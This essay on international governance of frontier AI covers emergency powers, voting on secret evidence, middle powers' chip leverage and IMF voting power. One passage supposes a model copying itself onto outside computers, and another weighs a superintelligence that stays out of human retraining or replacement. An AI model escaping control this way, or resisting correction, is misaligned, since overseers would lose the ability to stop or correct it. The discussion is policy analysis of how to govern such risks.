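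Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) come closer to measuring performance. They asked about 1,000 delegates from some 50 international organisations to rate their own organisation. According to Forethought, delegates gave lower ratings for problem-solving to organisations that decided by consensus. Ratings were higher for regional organisations than for global ones, and higher for those with autonomous secretariats and a practice of real deliberation.

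These results count against the consensus rule that Scher and colleagues chose, but they support the technical body, provided the two governments did not interfere with it. The preference for regional bodies suggests that a group of like-minded allies might work better than a global one. However, the survey measured delegates' opinions of organisations, most of which had nothing to do with fast-moving technology, so it can't show how quickly an AI board would act.

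Speed also matters in negotiating the agreement. Two governments can probably sign a treaty sooner than fifty can, especially if the fifty must first agree on who gets a seat. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, this is a strong reason to start with the United States and China, though not much of a reason to keep the treaty to those two. A treaty could start with two members and set a date for others to join the council or for the council's powers to expire. Scher and colleagues allow for expansion but set no date.

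### Emergency powers and waiting periods

A broad board can allow urgent action before it debates the decision. Both of the institute's 2025 drafts let the director-general make emergency changes that lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, and the fifteen-seat version allows only 24 hours for seeking consensus before a vote.

These periods are short compared with the delays company leaders now suggest. Amodei suggests a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

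| Procedure | Time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a limit, both 2025 drafts | Immediate, for up to 30 days | The director-general |
| Search for consensus, fifteen-seat draft | 24 hours, then a vote | A majority of the members voting |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps improve later ones | 14 days | The company |
| Amodei's suggested legal wait | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | American lawmakers would set it |
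| IAEA Board on Iran, from the June 2025 finding to the September 2026 referral | 15 months | A majority of the members voting |

On Amodei's figures, a broad board could take part without slowing anything down. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and a 60-day wait begins. An international team could test the model for four weeks and report to the board on 29 March. The board could debate for a day and vote on 30 March, leaving a month to repeat a disputed test or let the company fix a problem. With a 14-day wait, the team would have less than two weeks for testing, which would be tight but still leave time for a vote.

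This only works if the board sits permanently and learns about the model as soon as the wait begins. A board that moved at the IAEA's pace would be too slow. The 24-hour rule also favours governments that have experts on call, because a delegate from a small country may not reach the right minister in a day. Small countries could agree on their delegates' instructions in advance, such as supporting a temporary halt whenever the technical staff recommended one.

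The emergency powers also have a gap, because they cover limits on training, clusters and research, while Amodei's wait applies to what a finished model may do. The director-general could perhaps regulate the model's use by classing its work as restricted research, but writing that power into the treaty would be safer.

An emergency limit ends after thirty days unless the council renews it. In the two-member version of the council, either the United States or China could end the limit by refusing to renew it. China could do so if the limit hurt Chinese companies, even if it had caused no trouble elsewhere. In the fifteen-seat version, a majority could keep the limit in place over the objections of both. The larger council is therefore better able to maintain an emergency limit, provided that the frontier states obey it.

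The founders could also reverse the default, so that an emergency limit lasted until the council voted to lift it. That would give the director-general a great deal of power, and the frontier states would probably demand a veto over who held the post in return. Alternatively, the founders could lower the required majority if a deadlock dragged on, as Intelsat did after 60 days, though an AI council would want to do it within days.

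Some emergencies leave no time for any vote. If a model were copying itself onto outside computers, even two governments would take too long to agree. An official with authority to act, or an automatic shutdown, would have to deal with it, and the council could review the decision afterwards. The need for speed is a good reason to delegate emergency powers, but it has little bearing on how many states should vote on everything else.

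Anthropic's latest delay shows that not every big decision is rushed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Ortutay reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Six weeks would have been long enough for a standing board to examine the plans, but Anthropic had no duty to show them to one, and it can end the delay at any time.

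### Voting on secret evidence

Secrecy is a harder problem than speed. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But in the published report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

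If Canada had to use the published version to vote on whether Anthropic's next model could help build its successor, Canadian officials would know what METR had concluded but would not have seen most of the best evidence for it. They could trust METR, or vote no until they had seen more. Relying on Anthropic would be risky, because METR also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

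Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the redactions, since a public guide to speeding up AI research would help everyone do so. However, staff at METR, an outside organisation, did see the evidence. A board member needs the same kind of access, which is much more limited than publication.

Scher and colleagues effectively concede that secrecy is no reason to deny other countries a vote, since their council can give sensitive information to countries that join a debate without voting. If Japan can be trusted to read and debate the evidence, the real reason to stop it from voting would be that the United States and China don't want to be outvoted.

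The effect of secrecy also depends on who needs the votes. If a board must vote to pause a training run, the developer gains by revealing little, because members without evidence will hesitate to support a pause. If the developer needs the board's approval to start the run, members can refuse until they have seen enough evidence. The approval requirement in the five-state example would therefore help non-frontier states get information as well as influence.

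Board members could see the evidence through cleared representatives. Each country would name a few officials, the frontier state would vet them, and they would read the evidence in a secure room before voting. If each of fifteen members sent three readers, 45 people would see it. This raises the risk of a leak, though a member that leaked could lose its access.

The vetting gives the frontier state another veto, since it could reject any official who seemed likely to object. A treaty could limit this by letting each country nominate six people and requiring the host to accept at least three. A cleared official would also find it hard to explain a vote at home. The Canadian representative might advise the prime minister to oppose a popular model but be unable to say why. Governments already accept this problem in intelligence matters, even though it makes their decisions harder for parliaments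 and voters to check.

Shared technical staff would spread the secrets less widely. An international team would work inside the company and look at the raw data. It would answer questions the board had set in advance, such as whether the model has passed an agreed capability threshold, how much of the company's research AI now does, and whether the public risk report matches the internal figures. The board would see the answers, how confident the team was in them, and any dissent within the team, and would vote on that basis.

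Part of this arrangement already exists. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei notes that the September accord recommended similar steps across the industry. Non-frontier states could ask to choose some of these evaluators. The American government might find that easier to accept than a foreign vote, and it would give those states much better information than they have now, even without one.

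Relying on shared staff gives them much of the power, because a board that can't see the data can't tell whether it asked the right questions. The people most qualified to do the work also often come from the companies they would be judging. It would help to also have a few cleared representatives who could check the staff's reports.

Intelligence about another country is the most difficult case. Suppose American spies find signs of a secret training run in China. The United States would not want to share its sources with fifteen governments, which seems to favour a small council, but the only other voter in the two-member council is China. The council must approve any challenge inspection, and Article III's consensus rule has no exception for this decision, so the United States would have to persuade China with evidence it could not safely show them.

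Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting each government run its own intelligence and verification efforts alongside the technical body's. Washington could then act on what it knew, for example by imposing sanctions, without proving its case to anyone. But other countries would find it hard to tell a justified accusation from an invented one. A non-frontier state that both sides trusted might help. Its cleared experts could read the American evidence and report only whether it justified an inspection, although China would still have to let the inspectors in.

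## Fourth view: middle powers should rely on chips and their own projects

A leading state that gives other countries a vote on frontier AI can later ignore the vote or take it back. People who hold the fourth view therefore want middle powers to base their influence on their own AI systems and on things the leaders need and can't quickly replace.

The US government's brief restriction on foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 supports this view. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A treaty promising foreigners access would have helped them only if the US government had chosen to respect it.

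### What the leaders need from others

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced AI chips that TSMC makes. Only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply wafers and chemicals.

An embargo on any of these would mainly limit a company's growth. Chips already in a data centre would keep working, so the company could still run its existing models, finish a training run and sell the result. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that the cost of the leading computing cluster will grow 1.9-fold each year. At that rate, a company whose deliveries stopped today would, in a year, have about half the hardware it had planned.

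The times in this table are rough estimates, since no middle power has ever cut off a frontier state's chip supply.

| Source of leverage | What American companies would lose | How soon it would hurt | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | New machines, and servicing of old ones | A year or more for new machines; months for servicing | Controls on the American parts that ASML needs |
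| Taiwanese chip production | Most new AI chips | Weeks to months | Weaker American support against China |
| Japanese and Korean inputs | Memory, wafers and chemicals | Months, as stocks run down | Tariffs, and pressure through military alliances |
| Market access | Foreign revenue | At once | Tariffs |
| Talent | Some leading researchers | Years | Higher American salaries |
| Capital | Some new investment | Months to years | Limits on foreign investors |

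The Netherlands has the best-known chokepoint, ASML's chipmaking machines, but would find it hard to use alone. Most of the machines that make chips for American AI companies are in Taiwan, so an embargo on the United States would not affect them. To reach Nvidia, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC. Washington could also retaliate against ASML, because the company's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, and Brookings notes that US export rules already cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology.

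Taiwan could do the most damage but is the least likely to try, because it relies on American weapons and political support to deter a Chinese attack. Japan and South Korea face a milder version of the same problem, since both host American troops.

Governments can restrict market access much faster. European public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, according to Brookings, and could make their purchases conditional on safety tests. But retaliation can be just as fast. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Trump has also suggested a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada signs a major trade deal with China, Global News reports. Such threats seem to work even when Washington doesn't carry them out. The Logic quotes an observer, Bednar, as saying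 that Canada has been reluctant to confront American technology companies for fear of retaliation.

Talent gives middle powers less leverage than it appears to. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a Canadian who moved to California twenty years ago, whom Canada can't force to return. Talent may also matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

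Capital is easier to replace. If a Norwegian or Canadian fund pulled out, other investors would probably take its place. Five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Some countries could also gain influence by being trusted. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when the great powers can't verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, technologically capable middle powers can mediate between them and certify what each has done. This role invites little retaliation, but it works only if both sides want a mediator.

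A supplier that controls a chokepoint can do damage quickly. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Within about two months, carmakers were stopping production lines, and in June the United States agreed to relax some of its own export controls in return for renewed supplies. So a supplier can extract concessions from Washington, at least if it is as large as China and can survive very high tariffs in the meantime.

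The other dispute went badly for a middle power. At the end of September, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple, cheap chips in the Netherlands. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Car factories began to run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. It gave way even though the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce the world's most advanced chips.

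Brookings opposes any use of chip inputs as a weapon. It argues that this would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid, and that making the dependence on those inputs more visible should be enough to encourage restraint. That is sensible advice for protecting access to American models, but following it probably won't get Washington to accept a foreign vote on them.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

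The most ambitious use of this leverage would be to prevent superintelligence. A group of researchers has proposed a treaty that middle powers would sign without waiting for the United States or China. The treaty would take its limits and inspections from a separate framework, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and would supply the pressure to make other states join.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a government could show it was willing to take part without provoking a superpower or giving up much.

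The population threshold is the harder one to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30% of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. India, with nearly 18%, would take them past the threshold. Without India, they would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Neither threshold depends on chips, so the treaty could in principle take effect without the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, and its members would then have much less to threaten with.

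Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The treaty would also set red lines for AI research and specify in advance the penalties for crossing each one. As a country pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

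With fixed penalties, outsiders know what will happen if they cross a line, and members act together, so no single country takes all the retaliation. But somebody still has to decide whether a laboratory in California has crossed the line. If each member decided for itself, they might not act together. If they voted, a high threshold would let a few nervous governments block the penalties, and a low one would commit countries to an embargo they had voted against.

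One critic objected that the United States could put pressure on each member separately, instead of retaliating against the coalition as a whole, and make leaving early attractive. For example, it could offer South Korea lower tariffs to leave and threaten Canada with higher ones if it stayed. Each departure would make staying harder for the remaining members.

One of the proposal's supporters, replying for the team, conceded that the first version had not dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. But the supporter said the coalition would ultimately depend on governments truly believing that superintelligence threatened them. A government that expects to disappear under American domination is hard to bribe. This is a reasonable answer for governments that already believe this, but few have acted as if they do. Heavy penalties could also discourage governments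 from signing.

Timing is the other difficulty. If American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is a few years away, they may accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The drafters agree that even total isolation might then fail, but they reply that sanctions could at least slow the programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and colleagues' draft describes a similar last resort of targeted cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The threat is much more credible in that draft because the United States and China would enforce it.

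MIRI has also argued that a halt can work without every country if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have many of the factories and nearly all the lithography machines, but few of the chip designs and little of the cloud. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The treaty would be much stronger if either superpower joined.

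### A frontier project of their own

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier models together instead. Their blueprint, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, is for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The blueprint doesn't name the members. Its examples of available hardware are mostly European, and researchers from Canada, South Korea, Japan and India helped write it.

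Supporters of this view think countries without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they hold back, their economies and armed forces fall behind. Pooling helps because training is expensive but costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries can split the cost of one.

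Middle powers would start far behind. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equivalent to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States.

The blueprint gives no total budget. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion. The blueprint warns that its method has significant limitations, and there are good reasons to think these figures are too low. At the same growth rate, the leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, while MacAskill expects one costing about $1 trillion. The blueprint also counted on Europe having five "gigafactories", large public-private computing centres, by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first in roughly mid-2028.

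Abecassis and colleagues answer that a partnership could do well with less money by betting on new methods and reliability. They point to companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets. They add that the partnership would still be useful if it fell short, because it would train experts and build infrastructure.

The blueprint is much less specific about governance. It proposes a few core facilities, costs and benefits shared in proportion to contributions, and managers who are free to run operations under the oversight of member states. The founders would decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or release them openly. The blueprint gives no voting rule, so a country can't tell whether it could block the release of a model's weights. It does anticipate that members with different interests would struggle to agree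 to withhold the technology from everybody else.

Brookings recommends a more modest project in robotics and industrial AI, with clearer rules. Countries would receive access in return for contributions, and major allocations of money or computing power would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate decisions or block them alone. Even this project would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existing European and national funds can provide.

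Either project would still run mainly on American chips. Japan's Noetra, an industrial AI venture that Brookings would like to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The United States could block their sale to a project it disliked, so the partnership would need the chip suppliers' leverage just to get started.

A rival project could also make the race to superintelligence worse. American developers might cut safety work with another competitor close behind, and one more set of frontier weights would give thieves another target. Abecassis and colleagues reply that their project would not chase short-term profit, and that it could start a "race-to-the-top" for talent by offering researchers more responsible work. This is a good reason to expect the partnership's own models to be safer, but a weaker reason to expect the Americans to slow down, particularly if the partnership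 succeeds. A project too far behind to worry its competitors would add little to the race, but it would also give its members little bargaining power.

### Helping the United States for a price

Forethought advises middle powers not to build their own frontier models, mainly because catching up would be so hard. It proposes that liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States stay ahead of China and demand guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. They should ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

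The economic case depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI companies would keep only a small part of the value AI creates, because creating it also takes factories, skilled workers and suppliers. The second is that most of these are outside the United States. If both hold, countries with access to frontier models could stay rich without building their own.

Middle powers could host frontier companies' data centres, buy shares in the companies and use their models widely, so that cutting middle powers off would hurt the American side. They would also keep open the option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought accepts that this threat is far outside what governments now consider acceptable, but sees no other credible alternative to depending on American goodwill.

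The plan's two halves conflict, because the more closely Japan ties its industry and defence to an American victory, the less believable its threat to switch sides becomes. Washington is also trying to remove the option of switching. Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which says that countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power coalition that has nothing to do with China.

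The middle-power treaty proposal calls it the "Vassal's Wager" when a state allies with a superpower and hopes that it respects the state's sovereignty after it wins. Forethought proposes guarantees to improve the odds. One is a "kill switch", which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Another is a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. Forethought admits that the second would bind only if the United States could never retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. American voters might well find that insane, and foreign inspectors would struggle to verify it.

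Forethought concedes that stronger middle powers could make war more likely and drive competition to develop dangerous technology. But it also expects them to press the United States and China to slow down, and to provide a safeguard if American democracy fails. For a government that wants a say, the larger drawback is that the main bargain provides only access. Britain could use an American model on good terms and still have no power to delay its release.

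### What the coalition of 2026 has agreed

Canada's Mark Carney has done the most to promote cooperation among middle powers. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, he called on them to work together against pressure from greater powers and to form coalitions issue by issue with partners who shared enough common ground.

Canada and Germany then launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In April, Canada and Finland agreed to explore Finnish participation (Government of Canada, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). In June, Carney published a national strategy that Djuric describes as a bid to lead the middle powers (*Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, 2026). The agreements cover computing capacity, talent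 and research, and none commits its members to withhold anything from a frontier state.

BetaKit reports that an adviser at the Ottawa meeting that month said nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because "we don't have the right chips right now". In July, the American defence official Elbridge Colby argued that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. Carney has kept his options open. He accepted the idea of a US-led coalition at the G7, and in November he discussed AI with Xi Jinping. In its account of that meeting, Canada promises closer cooperation but gives no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

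The broadest agreement so far is a declaration that President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

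The declaration's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This covers some decisions that a rule about public release would miss, but the companies would control the shutdown. They promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, which for Anthropic and OpenAI presumably means mainly American authorities. The declaration gives governments no vote or veto and sets no shared limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks teeth.

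### Leverage as a way to win votes

Supply-chain leverage is a poor substitute for a vote on a particular model. If Canada and the Netherlands object to a release planned for next month, an embargo that takes a year to do damage comes too late. It would also harm the whole American chip industry over one company's decision. A government can vote against every release it dislikes, but it can't credibly threaten an embargo each time.

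Leverage is more useful for getting the vote in the first place. The Europeans influenced Intelsat most when they could still refuse to join, and Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of council seats for states with leverage over AI development. Chip suppliers could likewise make a long-term supply agreement conditional on a right to approve the release of model weights. They have not done so yet. Japan, South Korea and the EU joined Pax Silica, which concerns the supplies Washington needs, apparently without getting any say over American models.

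Middle powers would need to keep some leverage after signing, or the United States could ignore the votes it had granted. A treaty could let suppliers suspend deliveries of new chips and machines if a frontier state overrode a decision. This threat would work best in the next few years, because TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona and each new American factory weakens it.

Kenya has no chip industry to bargain with, so it would get a vote this way only if the countries that have one insisted on including it. Those countries might prefer to keep the seats for themselves.

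## Whether a vote restrains the strongest member: the IMF record

A vote on frontier AI would be worth little to Canada or the Netherlands if the United States got its way regardless. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, is a good place to look for evidence. It has used weighted voting since the 1940s, the United States has always had the most votes, and the Fund's loans affect American foreign policy more directly than Intelsat's satellites did.

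### How the IMF counts votes

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, which determines how much money it must provide, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset whose value follows a basket of five currencies. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

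Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). The quota accounts for 3,007 of these votes, so the other 1,452, about a third of the total, must be basic votes. The United States gets the same number of basic votes but has more than 830,000 votes altogether.

A formula guides the size of IMF quotas, giving gross domestic product a weight of 50%, openness to the world economy 30%, economic variability 15% and reserves 5% (Petróczy 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). Governments then negotiate the actual quotas, which can differ considerably from the formula's results.

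Every member has a seat on the Board of Governors, which usually meets once a year and decides the largest questions. An Executive Board of 25 directors handles everything else, including loans. The biggest members each have their own director, while most countries share one, who casts the whole group's votes as a block. Canada shares a director with Ireland and several Caribbean countries, including Jamaica. Canada holds about two thirds of the group's votes, so it can choose the director by itself, and that director casts Jamaica's votes along with the rest.

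At the IMF, loans and most other decisions need more than half of the votes cast. Some financial decisions, such as those on the IMF's investments, need 70% of all votes, and changes to quotas or to the founding treaty need 85%.

The United States has 16.49% of the IMF's votes. It can block a treaty change alone, because a change needs 85% and all the other members together have 83.51%. Forethought notes that no other country has such a veto, but groups can form one. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have a little over 14% of the votes, just too few to block a change. With Indonesia they have just over 15%, which is enough.

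### From votes to voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote matters. To calculate it, one lists every coalition with enough votes to win, counts how many of them each member could make lose by leaving, and divides each member's count by the sum of all members' counts.

In a body where X has 50 votes, Y has 30 and Z has 20, and a decision needs more than 50, three coalitions can win.

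| Winning coalition | Votes | If X leaves | If Y leaves | If Z leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 80 | 30, loses | 50, loses | – |
| X and Z | 70 | 20, loses | – | 50, loses |
| X, Y and Z | 100 | 50, loses | 70, still wins | 80, still wins |

X's departure turns a winning coalition into a losing one in three cases, and Y's and Z's departures do so in one case each, for a total of five. X therefore has 60% of the voting power, while Y and Z have 20% each, even though Y has ten more votes than Z.

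If the threshold rises to 85, only the coalition of all three members wins, and it loses if any of them leaves. Each member is needed in one winning coalition, so each has a third of the power. But the body can now act in only one case instead of three.

The IMF's Board of Governors has too many possible coalitions to list by hand, so Petróczy calculated the index by computer.

| Member | Voting power at 50% | Voting power at 85% | Share of votes |
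|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| Canada | 2.04% | 2.58% | 2.22% |
| Mexico | 1.66% | 2.33% | 1.80% |
| Netherlands | 1.63% | 2.31% | 1.76% |
| Kenya | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.14% |

With a 50% majority, the United States has much more power than its share of votes suggests, and the other countries in the table have slightly less. The other members' votes often split fairly evenly, and the US share of 16.49% can then decide the outcome. With an 85% majority, a winning coalition needs nearly all the large members and usually has few votes to spare. Losing Mexico can defeat a proposal almost as easily as losing the United States, so the two countries' voting power is much closer than at 50%.

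A high threshold evens out power by making almost every coalition too small to pass a decision. About half of all possible coalitions can pass one when the threshold is just above 50%, but only 26% can at 58%. Petróczy found that voting power matches vote shares most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%, which suggests that a country negotiating over an AI body should consider the threshold as carefully as its own share. A larger share doesn't reliably bring more power. Petróczy cites a 1980 study by Dreyer and Schotter of a change to the IMF's rules, under which 38 countries lost vote share but gained voting power.

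The United States' score of 2.90% is easy to misread because the index always divides 100% of the voting power among members, however rarely the body can act, and treats all coalitions as equally likely. It therefore gives Japan and the United States the same score when a proposal needs 85% of the votes, even though one supported by everyone but Japan passes with 93.86% and none can pass without the United States. The veto matters more than the score to a government that mainly wants to block proposals.

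The United States would have 52% of the votes in MacAskill's proposed AGI project, and ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. It would be the only member whose departure could make a winning coalition lose, so its Banzhaf index for those decisions would be 100% and every other member's would be zero. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives an example with the same result, using weights of 4, 2 and 1.

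### Waiting for Congress

In December 2010, IMF members agreed to double quotas, move about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and under-represented economies, and elect all executive directors. China would become the third-largest member. The United States would lose a fraction of a percentage point of quota share and keep its veto.

The Obama administration had negotiated the package and supported it, but the United States could not accept it without Congress's approval. The administration and Congress struggled over it for five years, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Congress approved the reform in December 2015 as part of a large spending bill. According to the IMF, the treaty amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, and members could then start paying for their larger quotas.

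Congress also got a rule change it wanted in return. In January 2016, the IMF repealed an exception, introduced for Greece in 2010, that had allowed very large loans to countries with doubtful debts if a default might spread to other countries.

The next reform is also stalled without United States consent. In December 2023, the Board of Governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which would leave each member's share of the votes unchanged. The increase needs the consent of members with 85% of total quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States was not among them, and it has about 17.4% of quotas (slightly more than its share of votes, because basic votes favour small members). Even if every other member consented, they would reach only 82.6%.

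In spring 2026, the US Treasury said it was still committed to getting Congress to approve the IMF quota increase. But Congress had left the increase out of a spending bill in March, and the request reappeared deep in an appendix to the next year's budget, Lawder reported for Reuters. In June, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have authorised American consent. The IMF's Executive Board can extend the deadline for consent by a simple majority, and in May it did so again, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

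The American veto can stop an IMF reform that nobody in Washington opposes, if Congress is busy with something else. An AI treaty that needed American ratification for each change to its voting rules would face the same problem, and its members might have much less time to wait.

The other members have found ways around the veto, though none gives them more votes at the IMF. They have kept the IMF's lending capacity nearly intact by extending loans to it, which were supposed to become less necessary after the quota increase. Some have also put money into institutions where the United States has no vote. China led the creation of one of these, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, while the 2010 IMF reform was pending. Britain and the Netherlands joined it and received about 3% and 1% of the votes.

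A larger shift in votes is further off. Emerging and developing economies produce 60% of world output but have 40% of the votes, according to Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. The review that could change this is due to end in 2028. In April 2026, members agreed only on a page of general principles (IMF, 2026). Under these principles, reform should be gradual and avoid excessive change in any country's share, and all members should carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner". The Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF, pointed out that the largest shareholder had still not ratified the last agreed reform.

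The veto is so useful to the United States at the IMF because the existing rules favor it, and they stay in place if nothing passes. If the United States needed approval to release a model, as in the five-state example, the same 85% threshold would work against it, because it would have to win another 68.5% of the votes. But this would help other states only if the United States accepted a refusal.

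### Stone's argument about informal control

The United States has no formal veto over IMF loans, which need only a simple majority. The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the United States can control them anyway when it cares enough.

Stone begins with the leading state's ability to act alone. An organisation without that state is worth much less to the others, so the state has a lot of power whatever the rules are. But it also wants the others to join, pay and cooperate, which they won't do if it decides everything. It therefore gives them more formal control than its strength would require, and keeps informal ways to override the rules in exceptional cases. The others keep taking part as long as these exceptions are rare and membership still benefits them, so the leading state has a reason to hold back.

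IMF staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing government, and management decides when to bring it to the Executive Board. Forethought notes that the Board tries to reach consensus and rarely votes formally. American officials who persuade management beforehand may therefore never need to win a vote.

Stone's statistical evidence comes from how the IMF treats different borrowers. His 2004 study of African countries in the 1990s looked at loans the IMF suspended after governments broke their promises. Suspensions tended to be shorter for countries with influential patrons, as measured, for example, by American aid or ties to France. A 2008 study covered the conditions attached to IMF loans between 1992 and 2002. As Stone's theory predicts, the IMF seemed fairly free to make its own decisions in ordinary cases, but the United States had more influence when a country that mattered to it was in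 serious financial trouble.

Several well-known episodes also fit.

- **Mexico, 1995.** With strong American backing, the IMF's management more than doubled a planned loan, to $17.8 billion, within days. Several European directors were angry enough to abstain, but the loan went through.
- **The managing director, 2000.** The Clinton administration refused to accept Germany's first candidate to run the IMF, Caio Koch-Weser. The choice needs only a simple majority, and Koch-Weser led an informal poll of the directors. He withdrew anyway.
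- **Iran, 2020.** Iran asked for $5 billion in emergency lending during the pandemic. The United States opposed it, and the Executive Board never approved the loan.

Not all critics accept that the United States controls the IMF. Mark Copelovitch studied nearly 200 loans made between 1984 and 2003 and argued in 2010 that the five largest shareholders act as a group. In his account, loan terms depend on how exposed these countries' banks are to the borrower and whether the five countries agree, and IMF staff have more freedom when the five disagree. Stephen Nelson argued in 2014 that staff give easier terms to governments whose officials share their economic beliefs. Those shared beliefs could explain some apparent favours to American allies.

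The theory is also hard to disprove, because generous IMF treatment of an American ally looks like informal control, while strict treatment can be explained by saying that Washington didn't care enough to intervene. Stone partly avoids this problem by using measures of American interest, such as aid, that don't depend on how the IMF treated the country. But aid is a crude measure of how hard a president would press the IMF, and successful private pressure leaves few records.

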